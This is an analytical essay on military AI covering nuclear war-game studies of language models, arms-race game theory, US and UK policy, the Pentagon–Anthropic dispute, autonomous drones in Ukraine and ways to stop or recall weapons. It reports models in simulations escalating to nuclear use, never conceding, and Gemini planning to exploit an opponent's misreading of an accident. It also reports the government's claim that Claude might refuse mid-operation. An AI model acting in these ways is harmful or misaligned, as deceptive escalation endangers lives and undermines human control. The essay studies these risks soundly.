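| With an instruction to think about balancing aims and risks | 4.61 | −28% |
| With randomness reduced by half | 3.96 | −38% |
| With randomness close to zero | 3.33 | −48% |
| With an instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

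The randomness setting, known as temperature, determines how often a model picks a less likely word. There were about six nuclear actions in all ten runs with the original instructions and none with the de-escalation instruction.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that an alarming score can partly reflect careless instructions. But they didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model that gave in to every demand could have scored very well. And if adding fewer than 50 words can make a model's advice this much less aggressive, an officer under pressure could presumably word a request in a way that makes it more aggressive.

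### Payne's nuclear tournament

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used much stronger models in a two-player game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each game, the two players led invented nuclear powers loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

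In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next action, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options described only in words. For the analysis, Payne gave each option a number, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war. A side gained territory by acting more forcefully than its opponent, and a large enough lead ended the game.

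Eight of the options were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to surrender, and no model ever chose any of them. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting position, which the models chose 45 times, in about 7 per cent of their moves. Tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller type meant for the battlefield, appeared in 95 per cent of games. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other backed down only 25 per cent of the time.

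Payne finds the missing concessions "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". The game's design makes them less puzzling, because the side that acts more forcefully gains territory and territory decides the winner. A concession therefore usually moved a side closer to defeat. Payne also gave the leaders ambitious or image-conscious personalities and told some of them that their opportunity might not return. Real leaders can gain by conceding, for example when a rival concedes something in return. The result does show that none of the models would accept losing the game for the sake of peace.

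GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on whether the scenario had a deadline. It was cautious in the four open-ended games against other models and lost them all, but it won six of the eight games with a deadline. The median of its highest action per game rose from 175, which is nuclear posturing, to 900, which is in the range of threats to launch a strategic strike. Its opponents had often learned to predict restraint, and they failed to predict the change.

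A deadline makes waiting hopeless for the side that is behind, much as fear of a surprise attack can make waiting look more dangerous than striking. If the same happens with real decision-support systems, a model that gives careful advice in an exercise without time pressure may give very different advice in a real crisis. However, Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stakes, because the deadlines came with particular scenarios, such as a regime fighting for survival.

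The tournament also suggests that escalation depends on which systems meet. One scenario, a test of an alliance, produced very different games:

| Players | Highest action | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | 850, a threat of strategic nuclear strikes | 16 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude | 575, beyond the first use of tactical nuclear weapons | 19 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | 125, nuclear signalling | 40 turns |

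Each row is a single game, so chance may explain some of the difference. But the pattern fits the feedback model, in which growth depends on both sides' factors. An army that tests its software only against a copy of that software might find it stable, but it could become unstable against a different opponent.

### An execution error that ended in nuclear war

Three actions in the tournament reached strategic nuclear war, level 1,000. Two were GPT-5.2's, and both resulted from an accident rule in Payne's game, which gave each nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming one to three steps more extreme. GPT-5.2 had chosen level 950, a final nuclear warning, in one game and level 725, an expanded nuclear campaign, in the other, and the rule raised both to level 1,000. Payne writes in a few footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, but he makes clear in the results that only Gemini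 ever did so deliberately.

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars were therefore errors of execution, in which the simulated armed forces did something other than what the "leader" ordered. The first case is especially stark because a one-step error turned a final warning, which is still only a threat, into a full launch. In the second, GPT-5.2 described its intended strikes as "strictly limited to military targets", but this did not limit the strikes that followed.

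GPT-5.2 is partly to blame, since an expanded nuclear campaign would itself have been a catastrophe. But a leader who always stops one step short of disaster is safe only if every order is executed exactly. Even an error of three steps in executing an order to return to the starting line would not have destroyed any cities.

Such accidents become likely over many actions. If each nuclear-level action has a 10 per cent chance of an accident, the chance of at least one accident in 20 actions is 88 per cent (1 − 0.9²⁰). Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games. Payne chose the 10 per cent rate himself, so the tournament illustrates what happens when orders go wrong but provides no evidence about how often real orders do.

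Only the side that had the accident learned that it was one, so the other side saw a stronger action and could not tell that it was unintended. Some models planned to exploit the confusion. After an accident of its own, Gemini proposed taking advantage of the impression that it was more reckless than it was. In the feedback model, such an accident makes one action larger, and every later reply starts from that higher level.

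### Does a model give the same advice twice?

Payne's players acted directly. But most nuclear-armed states have promised to leave nuclear decisions to people, so a government is more likely to ask a model for advice. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested what models would recommend.

The benchmark, published in August 2026, has 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied which country was making the decision and asked eight models every question five times, with the options in random order, collecting 380,560 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force.

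The two nuclear options together made up from 8 per cent of answers for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers. The researchers worry more about advisers that make nuclear threats seem normal than about a model that orders a launch.

The answers also varied a lot between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and in 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This is still far more agreement than chance would produce, since five random picks from five options would all match only about once in 625 questions. But an officer who asked one of these models the same question twice could get a nuclear threat the first time and a conventional one the second.

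Asking the same question more times doesn't fully solve this. If a model recommends nuclear use in 1 per cent of its answers to a question, five runs have a 95 per cent chance of missing it (0.99⁵). The tests used a fairly high randomness setting, so a lower one would presumably make the answers more consistent. But consistent answers aren't necessarily cautious. Gemini gave consistent answers to 72 per cent of the escalation questions, the highest share of any model, and it also recommended nuclear use most often.

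The country in the question also made a large difference. Nuclear options averaged 31 per cent when North Korea was deciding and 10 per cent when the United States was. Jensen and colleagues avoid calling this bias, because some countries do threaten nuclear use earlier than others. Extra sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike mattered less. They raised the nuclear share by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, and had no clear effect on the other five models.

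The format was narrow, so the models couldn't ask for more information, consult an ally or attach conditions to an offer. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 19 per cent of the escalation answers, often to combine options or attach conditions. The researchers also had no answers from human experts for comparison. Experts might disagree with each other just as much, though a single expert would probably be more consistent from one hour to the next.

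### From simulated crises to fielded systems

Both studies tested GPT-5.2. In Payne's tournament, it crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 64 per cent of its games, including every game with a deadline. In the benchmark, it recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its escalation answers. The figures measure different things, since one long game offers many chances to cross a threshold. Still, a reader who knew only one study would have a very different impression of the model from a reader who knew only the other. Neither figure is an estimate of what the model would do in a real crisis.

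Simulations help researchers find ways things can go wrong and compare models under identical conditions. If a simulation suggests that a deadline or an accident might affect the outcome, an army can look for the same weakness in its own system. But simulations can't show how likely a war is, because the researchers decide how often crises occur, what counts as winning and which actions are available.

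The results also have little bearing on most automated weapons now in service. Patriot's software classifies tracks and calculates where to send an interceptor, but doesn't reason about a rival's reputation. The results are more relevant to language models that summarise intelligence or draft options for a commander. A person usually decides whether to act on a model's recommendation, and neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues tested whether that person would accept bad advice. A deployed system may also have its own instructions, documents and tools, all of which can change its answers.

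Developers have already replaced the models Payne used, as he expected, and the newer ones need their own tests. A successor may be more cautious, or it may be better at winning and therefore more willing to take risks, and nobody can tell which from an older model's results. Even an update to the same model could change how it behaves under a deadline.

A more informative trial would take the exact system an army plans to field, connect it to the sensors and weapons it would control, and run it thousands of times with deadlines, false reports and orders that go wrong. The army could then measure its own factor, *a*, but it would still have to guess its enemy's, *b*, because it can't obtain the enemy's software.

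It could respond by keeping *a* low. With a factor of 0.5, an exchange would escalate only if the enemy answered each blow with one more than twice as strong. But an enemy that notices the low factor can exploit it. In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2's restraint became predictable, and its opponents pressed harder and won every time. A force can reduce this problem by limiting only what its machines may do without approval and leaving commanders free to order a stronger response, provided that the machines can protect the commanders until they have had time to decide.

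## Is the automation of warfare unstoppable?

Commanders who limit what their machines may do without approval have to worry about enemies who set no such limits. This worry is behind much of the talk that nobody can stop the automation of war. Simonetti and Tripodi called the trend impossible to halt, which could mean at least three things:

- No state can afford to abstain, because its rivals will automate anyway.
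- Armed forces cannot go back once they depend on automation.
- Nobody can halt an automated operation once it is under way.

The last claim is mostly about engineering, since it is true of a missile with no abort command but not of one that its crew can divert. The other two, which I'll call the race claim and the dependence claim, are about what governments and armed forces are willing to do.

### The race as a game

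Suppose two rival countries each choose between automation and restraint, which means that people keep approving attacks. The table gives invented payoffs for one country under three sets of assumptions. Higher numbers are better, and the rival faces the same payoffs.

| Outcome for a country | Prisoner's dilemma | Coordination game | Automation that backfires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both show restraint | 4 | 4 | 4 |
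| It automates alone | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Both automate | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| It shows restraint alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by automating, whatever its rival does (a payoff of 5 instead of 4 if the rival refrains, and 2 instead of 0 if it automates). Both countries therefore automate and get 2, although both would prefer the 4 they would get if neither did. Promises not to automate don't help, because each side gains by breaking them.

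The coordination game changes only the value of automating alone, which is now 3, perhaps because a fast automated force might start a war by accident. A country that expects restraint from its rival now does best by showing restraint too, so mutual restraint is stable. Mutual automation is also stable, since neither side wants to be the only one holding back. If a country thinks its rival will show restraint with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* and automation is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint is better when *p* is above two thirds.

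In some cases, a country should show restraint even if its rival doesn't. Automatic nuclear launch on warning is probably one of them. If Russia let a computer fire its missiles on a satellite alarm, the United States wouldn't protect Americans from a Russian false alarm by copying the policy, and it would add the danger of an American one.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a country would automate its military even if it were certain that its rival would not. Transformer describes the arms race as a textbook prisoner's dilemma in which everyone keeps going because nobody trusts the others to stop, but lack of trust is the problem in a coordination game. Reassurance can be enough to end a race that is a coordination game, whereas ending a prisoner's dilemma requires someone to change the payoffs.

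Verification can change these payoffs. Suppose inspectors have a probability *d* of catching a cheat before it gains any advantage, and the other country then automates too. In the prisoner's dilemma, cheating on a restrained rival is then worth 5 − 3*d* on average. This is less than the 4 from mutual restraint if *d* is above one third, so inspection can work even if it is far from perfect. In the coordination game, a 50 per cent chance of detection lowers how confident a country must be that its rival will hold back, from 67 to 40 per cent.

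Cheating is hard to catch in time because an operator can turn off an approval requirement in seconds, possibly on the first day of a war.

Governments also have to guess their payoffs. Officials who overestimate the advantage of automating alone will mistake a coordination game for a prisoner's dilemma and help create the race they expected.

### American policy

In January 2026, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, adopted a new AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). In the memo setting it out, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth described military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that an AI system might not do what its users intend.

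Hegseth wanted new commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to repeat earlier tests. He created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law, and he listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers". One of his seven lead projects is to develop AI agents for work ranging from campaign planning to "kill chain execution".

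His ranking of the risks can't be right for every use. A mistaken missile strike does far more harm than a late supply forecast, but the memo has no separate rule for each.

Some of the momentum comes from the policy itself. Future funding is to depend mainly on how much people use each AI system and how it affects their missions, and exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI may lose money. An officer who prefers a manual method therefore has a financial reason to give it up, regardless of what China does. In April 2026 Hegseth told Congress that the armed forces would soon have a "sub-unified command" for autonomous warfare, according to Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*. Its staff's careers would depend on automation continuing.

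Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) goes further, claiming that the memo "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate human judgement over the use of force. The memo's public text doesn't mention that requirement. But Hegseth ordered officials to bring existing AI policy into line with the memo, so they could still weaken the requirement.

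### The break with Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, a supplier that wanted to stay out of part of the race to automate warfare. The Pentagon had asked for the right to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought current models were too unreliable for such weapons and offered to work with the Pentagon on improving their reliability.

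Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described the restrictions as much broader. In a television interview reported in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which made Claude useless to military suppliers. The government also argued in court that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and cost lives. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the government's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's warning that a possible operation would violate its terms. Anthropic later resolved the refusals, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

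The Pentagon worried that a machine would not carry out a right order, whereas critics of automation usually worry that it will carry out a wrong one. The Pentagon's fear is reasonable when troops depend on a model in the middle of a battle. It is a weaker objection to a company that states its limits before signing a contract, because the customer still has time to find another supplier.

The Pentagon found another supplier within hours. On 27 February Hegseth ordered officials to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label normally used for companies tied to foreign adversaries. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. It said that the Pentagon could not use its technology to direct autonomous weapons, and that its models would run only in data centres, not on weapons. But critics quoted by Transformer pointed out that a model in a data centre can still do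 most of the work that leads up to a strike. OpenAI also promised human control only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires it, and the Pentagon can change its own policy.

Anthropic has had mixed results in court. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a different law. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged it to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing.

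The dispute is good evidence that one company can't hold back a determined government when its competitors are willing to sell. It is weak evidence for the claim about a race between states, because no foreign rival forced the Pentagon to demand unrestricted use. The Pentagon could have accepted Anthropic's two exceptions and still used Claude for almost everything else.

### The British debate

British policy since 2022 has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. In May 2026 Al Carns, then armed forces minister, said there must be a human in the loop but also an ability to remove the human when required, "because our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop", according to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. He insisted this was consistent with existing policy.

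Researchers at RUSI, a British defence institute, often heard the same argument from military practitioners. Their report, *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), also quotes slides for the Digital Targeting Web, a British project to connect sensors, commanders and weapons. One slide gives the principle "automation by default, human by exception". Another calls for legal and ethical safeguards to speed up operations, not constrain them. The researchers reply that safeguards inherently slow operations because they add steps.

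The argument that armies must automate because their adversaries do holds only where an enemy's haste makes their own checks riskier. If Russian drones choose targets by themselves, a British battery may well have less time to shoot them down. But when an officer spends ten minutes checking whether a building is still a barracks, the delay is no riskier because a Russian officer skipped the same check.

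British ministers haven't settled this question. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, found that the new government had strengthened its commitment to military AI. Yet defence minister Luke Pollard said in a parliamentary answer that people must remain responsible for decisions on the use of force, and that Britain had joined the consensus on preparing a UN instrument (UA.News, *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*).

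### What jamming has done in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides the strongest evidence for the claim that an arms race is driving automation, because jamming puts any force whose drones need a pilot until the end of an attack at a disadvantage. The Bumblebee, an AI-guided drone used by Ukraine, can finish an attack by itself after a person has picked the target. The Saker Scout can also search for targets, using computer vision to recognise infantry and 47 types of military equipment.

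Some drones have apparently attacked without human control. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, a Ukrainian developer said that ten drones lost their link, then identified and attacked targets by themselves, reportedly killing Russian soldiers. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Investigators found cameras and an AI chip in it but no antenna, and Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded that nobody had been steering it.

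Jamming gives armies a reason to automate their drones even if the enemy's drones all have pilots, so that reason would remain if both sides trusted each other to keep people in control. But it is mainly a reason to let a drone stay on a target that a person has already chosen, and letting the drone choose the target is a further step. There are also ways to resist jamming without automation. Russia and Ukraine both fly drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't affect, although the cable limits range and can snag.

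The drones also have practical limits. Transformer mentions short battery life and lower accuracy than skilled human pilots. Larger swarms also face overloaded radio links and limited onboard computing power, according to *Как искусственный интеллект меняет правила ведения войны* in the Russian magazine Эксперт. The article also lists human attention as a limit, but this one leads to more automation, because an operator with too many drones has to leave more decisions to them.

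Mistakes can also hurt the country that launched the drone. In May 2026 two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility hit one in Latvia, a NATO member that supports Ukraine. Ukraine blamed Russian jamming. The Financial Times reported a theory within the Latvian military that jamming had disrupted the drones, which then locked on to the wrong facility by themselves.

Commanders have their own reasons to want control. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) quotes a senior American special operations officer as saying that troops must be careful that AI delivers violence "only where we intend it to be delivered". TVN24's *Szef RAF* reports that the head of the Royal Air Force wants technology to support human judgement without replacing responsibility. These statements are easy to make, but the motive behind them is believable, since a commander answers for a drone that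 hits an ally.

### Can armed forces go back?

Dropping a supplier is possible. The Pentagon used Claude in the Iran war even after its talks with Anthropic had collapsed, but set itself a deadline of 30 September 2026 to stop. A spokesperson later told MeriTalk that the Pentagon had stopped (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). Michael's answer in November was narrower. He ruled out only war work, supply chain work and the tasks that Anthropic refuses.

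The Pentagon replaced Claude with another AI model, which is much easier than giving the work back to people. Defense.info's *Balancing Performance and Cognitive Dependence* (2026) argues that models are largely interchangeable and that the real dependence is on the platform that connects them to sensors and data. Giving up Maven, the Pentagon's platform, would therefore be a harder test than giving up Claude.

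An army that has automated targeting can return to human staff only slowly, because it must train replacements for the people it cut. RUSI notes that platforms like Maven reduce the number of targeting staff an army needs. Suppose an army has cut its targeting staff from 2,000 to 20. If it can train 400 people a year and a tenth of the staff leave each year, it will need almost seven years to get back to 2,000. It may need longer if few of the remaining 20 can teach the old methods.

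Soldiers' skills decline as well as their numbers. Kunertova (2026) argues in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* that military AI creates more room for human error and miscalculation. One likely cause is loss of practice, because people who seldom do a task by hand have to take over when the software fails, usually when the task is hardest. The US Army made this problem worse by cutting Patriot training.

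Still, armed forces have recovered lost skills. The US Navy stopped teaching most of its new officers to navigate by the stars in the 2000s, then brought the lessons back in about 2015 because an enemy might disrupt satellite navigation. A few hours of lessons cost far less than 2,000 analysts, but an army would have the same reason to keep some manual targeting. The claim that dependence on automation can't be reversed is therefore roughly true during a war, but it is false over a decade of peace if someone pays for the spare staff.

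### When restraint has held

In October 1995, governments agreed to ban laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. The United States and China had both been developing such weapons, but no army is known to have made them a regular part of its arsenal since. The ban has lasted without inspectors, probably because armies had less to gain from using the weapon alone than from mutual restraint. They gave up little, since they could still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and disable sensors, and they had other ways to stop enemy soldiers. Generals also didn't want their own troops blinded.

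The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted missile defences, which both superpowers valued highly. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted the limits because each expected the other to answer a large defence by building more missiles. Satellites could detect the big radars and launch sites that a national defence would need. When the Soviet Union built a radar in a forbidden location in Siberia, American satellites detected it before it was in operation, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the violation.

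The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty failed even though its verification worked. In 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw, because he thought a defence against smaller hostile states was worth more than the treaty. Russia was by then too weak for its likely response to worry him much. Even verification that detects cheating can't keep a country in an agreement its leaders no longer want.

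Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch is more hopeful, citing the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. When Common Dreams asked her about the attitude of "if we don't build it, they will", she answered that other states had created norms that the major powers eventually followed. She is partly right, as the United States used almost no landmines for decades even though it hadn't joined the treaty. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they were leaving it because they feared a Russian attack. A norm that holds in peacetime may not survive a serious threat, when the pressure to automate is also greatest.

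### Could arms control work for AI?

Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) that AI researchers should take a leading role in answering this question and that diplomats lack the technical tools to verify limits on military AI. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. No comparable instrument can establish how an AI system will behave in a crisis.

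Fujimoto and Benz suggest research on ways to inspect model weights, code and logs without exposing every secret, and on monitoring the computing power used for military AI. They expect computing power to be a better indicator of danger in military systems than in AI generally, but present this as a hypothesis to test. The hypothesis seems more plausible for the large models that advise headquarters than for drones, because some drones in Ukraine recognise targets with a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer too weak for any limit on computing power to cover.

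Fujimoto and Benz take the objections to AI arms control seriously. Inspections can reveal weaknesses to an enemy, and the treaty that bans biological weapons has never had a formal verification system, partly because the same laboratories do civilian and military work. Software is even harder to inspect. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026, and Fujimoto and Benz concede that the time for AI arms control may not have come. Countries could start with confidence-building measures, such as telling each other how they test their systems.

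The automation of warfare may be stoppable, because a country has a selfish reason to want its enemies to keep people in control: an enemy's malfunction can kill its own citizens too. That makes a coordination game, in which each country would keep people in control if the others did, more likely than talk of a race suggests. Inspection would still be a problem, because an antenna on a drone shows only that a person could control it.

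People who call automation inevitable often mean something narrower. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, thinks that acting at AI speed brings more advantage than waiting for slow-moving international norms. Yet she would keep a person in the loop for decisions that commit a country or risk escalation, and let machines take the initiative elsewhere. OpenAI, Anthropic and the US armed forces all seem to expect fully autonomous weapons eventually, but Anthropic gave up a $200 million contract in a dispute over when and how to introduce them. Coyle objects that governments use the race to avoid responsibility for such choices. She is right that governments have choices, although they have fewer when they face jamming or a missile salvo.

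### Which steps of the kill chain

The claim that an arms race makes automation unstoppable is most convincing for finding and tracking targets. Software that sorts images is useful whatever a rival does, civilian companies sell much of the same technology, and no inspector could tell which pictures an army had run through it. The claim also fits two parts of engaging targets, shooting down missiles and steering a jammed drone through its last seconds of flight.

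States are unlikely to stop using machines to identify targets at the fix step, but no rival can force them to rely on machine identification alone. Checking a second source may take too long when the target is a moving launcher, but rarely when it is a building. The claim that automation is unstoppable is weakest at the target step, where somebody approves the attack. For planned strikes, approval takes up little of the available time, and a country can keep this step without a treaty or trusting its rivals. The same is true of approving a second strike after software has assessed the first as a miss.

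Dependence on the software could still reduce officers' approval of targets to a formality. An army that wants its officers to be able to refuse a target has to keep employing some of the analysts who might notice an outdated file, even when the software seems to have made them redundant.

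## How can people keep the power to refuse, stop or recall?

An analyst who notices that a target's file is outdated can refuse the target before anyone fires at it. After launch, people can stop the attack only if the weapon can accept a stop order and the order reaches it. Governments can require weapons to have this ability, but whether it works depends on the engineering.

### Ways to limit or stop a weapon

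Commanders can limit where a weapon may attack, for how long, and which types of target. Tighter limits reduce the number of unexpected situations the weapon can encounter. Suppose a drone searches 100 square kilometres for two hours, one civilian truck enters each square kilometre every hour, and the software mistakes one truck in 200 for a missile launcher. The drone encounters 200 trucks and on average attacks one. If it searches a quarter of the area for half the time, it encounters 25 trucks, and the expected number of mistakes falls to one eighth.

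These limits add no delay during an attack, but the drone won't strike a launcher just outside the boundary until someone changes the order. They also fail if the drone can't correctly determine its position or identify a target. Patriot's limits on what it could shoot at didn't protect a British Tornado that its software had classified as an anti-radiation missile.

An order can also expire unless someone renews it. This protects against orders that have outlived their purpose, for example because a ceasefire has begun or the commander has been killed. But if 50 drone groups each need a renewal every 15 minutes, a single officer has 18 seconds for each and will probably start renewing them without looking. An enemy can also end an attack by jamming the renewal signal.

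An abort link lets people call off a weapon after launch. It doesn't delay the launch, so it suits weapons that must be fired quickly. But it only helps if someone discovers the mistake while the weapon is in flight. In 2003 the officer whose order led a Patriot launcher to fire on a US Navy jet could still have aborted the interceptor, but did not. Jamming can also block an abort signal. Opponents of fitting nuclear missiles with a destruct command often warn that an enemy who learned the code could call off a whole attack.

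A circuit breaker automatically pauses fire after an anomaly, such as two sensors disagreeing about a target. It can stop a shared error before it affects every weapon, or interrupt a chain of automated responses before it escalates. But the pause blocks correct shots too. A battery facing 300 drones should fire unusually often, so a breaker triggered by the rate of fire could disable it when the city it defends needs it most. An enemy might trigger the breaker deliberately. People can also restart fire by mistake, as in Iraq, where an officer who apparently meant only to ready Patriot launchers restarted automatic fire.

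Checking targets against a separate data source can catch errors caused by wrong database entries and old pictures. This takes seconds if another sensor is already watching the target, and hours if someone has to request a new satellite image. But sources that look separate may have copied the same file. Suppose 20 of 1,000 targets are wrong and an independent check catches 80 per cent of the errors, leaving four wrong targets. If half the checks use data from the original file without anyone realising, those checks catch nothing and 12 wrong targets remain.

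Finally, commanders can widen a machine's authority in stages. It might first propose targets, then attack the types it has identified reliably, and later attack others. This addresses the lack of evidence at the start of a war, but it slows the response most in the first hours. A machine that does well in a quiet first stage may still fail in heavier fighting, particularly if the enemy has saved its deceptions for later. The plan for Golden Dome would also widen authority, but as the attack speeds up, whether or not the software has been shown to be more reliable.

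Jamming can defeat several safeguards at once by cutting the abort link, blocking outside data and disrupting the drone's positioning. Expiry still works, because the weapon stops unless it receives a signal to continue. Trains that brake when the driver lets go of a handle use the same principle. Expiry is less suitable for a warship's last line of defence, since a gun that switches off when nobody responds could leave an injured crew unprotected.

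### A drone group that loses contact

Suppose a commander orders a group of drones to find and strike mobile missile launchers within a set area for two hours. The drones choose targets themselves while an operator watches and can stop them. After 40 minutes the operator loses contact with the drones and can't tell whether the enemy is jamming the link or a relay has broken.

Commanders could have given the drones one of three rules for this situation:

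- Continue. The drones keep attacking until the two hours are up.
- Pause. They hold fire and circle until contact returns and the operator tells them to resume.
- Expire. The order lapses unless someone renews it every 15 minutes. The last renewal was at minute 30, so the drones stop at minute 45 and fly home. Attacking again would take a new order.

To compare the rules using invented figures, suppose the drones make one strike every ten minutes. A correct strike saves two lives by preventing a missile launch, and a wrong one kills ten people. One strike in 20 is wrong while the operator watches, and one in ten is wrong without contact. On average, a strike saves a net 1.4 lives with contact (0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 10) and 0.8 without it. The table counts only what happens after minute 40.

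| Rule | Contact never returns | Contact returns at minute 60 | Ceasefire at minute 60, no contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 6.4 lives saved | 10 lives saved | 1.6 lives saved, then six strikes during the ceasefire |
| Pause | 0 | 8.4 lives saved | 0, and no strikes |
| Expire | 0.4 lives saved | 0.4 lives saved | 0.4 lives saved, and no strikes during the ceasefire |

Continuing looks best until a ceasefire becomes possible. Suppose breaking a ceasefire would restart the war and kill 1,000 people. If contact never returns, pausing is then better than continuing once the chance of a ceasefire in those 80 minutes exceeds about 0.6 per cent. A commander might reasonably let the drones continue in the middle of a long war with no talks under way. The drones should stop if the fighting is about to start or diplomats are close to a deal.

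Pausing an order and letting it expire differ mainly in what happens if contact returns. Paused drones can resume at once, but they use fuel and may be shot down while circling. An operator who presses "resume" without checking may also send them back to an area that has changed. If the order has expired, someone must issue a new one, which takes longer but gives them a reason to check the area again.

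An enemy who learns that jamming stops the drones will jam them every time. A fourth rule reduces this problem by letting the drones finish attacks on launchers that the operator had already approved. Striking two such launchers would save 2.8 lives on average if they hadn't moved. The drones wouldn't look for new targets, and they would probably finish before anything important changed.

In an April 2026 policy proposal, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation said the strongest military case for autonomy is that communications can be lost. But when they are lost, nobody can recall a drone that makes a mistake. The fourth rule gives up some of autonomy's military benefit to limit that danger.

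### What can tests of AI agents establish?

Giving a machine more authority in stages makes sense only if testers can show what it does at each stage. That is harder to show for AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps, choose their own sources and software tools, and may retain information from earlier work. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which will use such agents to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present options to commanders. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

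Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined whether existing methods could support such a promise. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, which they sorted into four groups:

- Testers can specify the system well enough for a sample of cases to represent the rest.
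- The system remains stable, so that last month's results still apply.
- Tests of the parts reveal how the assembled system will behave.
- People can supervise it.

AI agents weaken all eight assumptions. An agent that remembers its work is a slightly different system a week later, even if nobody has updated it. It may also query a source it never used in testing. When several agents work together, each can produce a valid answer that conflicts with the others.

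Errors can also build up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all 20 steps of a task right only 82 per cent of the time (0.99²⁰). The success rate could be higher if the agent notices and corrects its mistakes, or lower if one mistake makes the next more likely. Testing the agent on single answers can't show which of these happens over a whole task.

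Richard and colleagues separate an assurance case into claims, evidence and an argument that connects them. They think the argument is the weak part of the case when the system is an AI agent, because testers can meet every requirement and collect accurate data without showing that the agent will behave the same way in service.

Narrower claims are easier to support. Testers may be able to show that an agent works within a defined mission, that its results stay within a known range from run to run, or that every step it took was sound, not just its final answer. Engineers can also enforce some limits with separate code that runs alongside the agent. If that code blocks any strike request outside an approved area, testers can try to break the block without predicting everything the agent might attempt. But testers still can't show that the agent will give good advice in a war unlike the tests.

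Some evidence about a system can come only from using it, so Richard and colleagues treat fielding it as a decision that officials must keep renewing. Evidence should expire under conditions set in advance, and a named person or office should be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. For example, approval might lapse after three months, or earlier if the system gains access to a new database.

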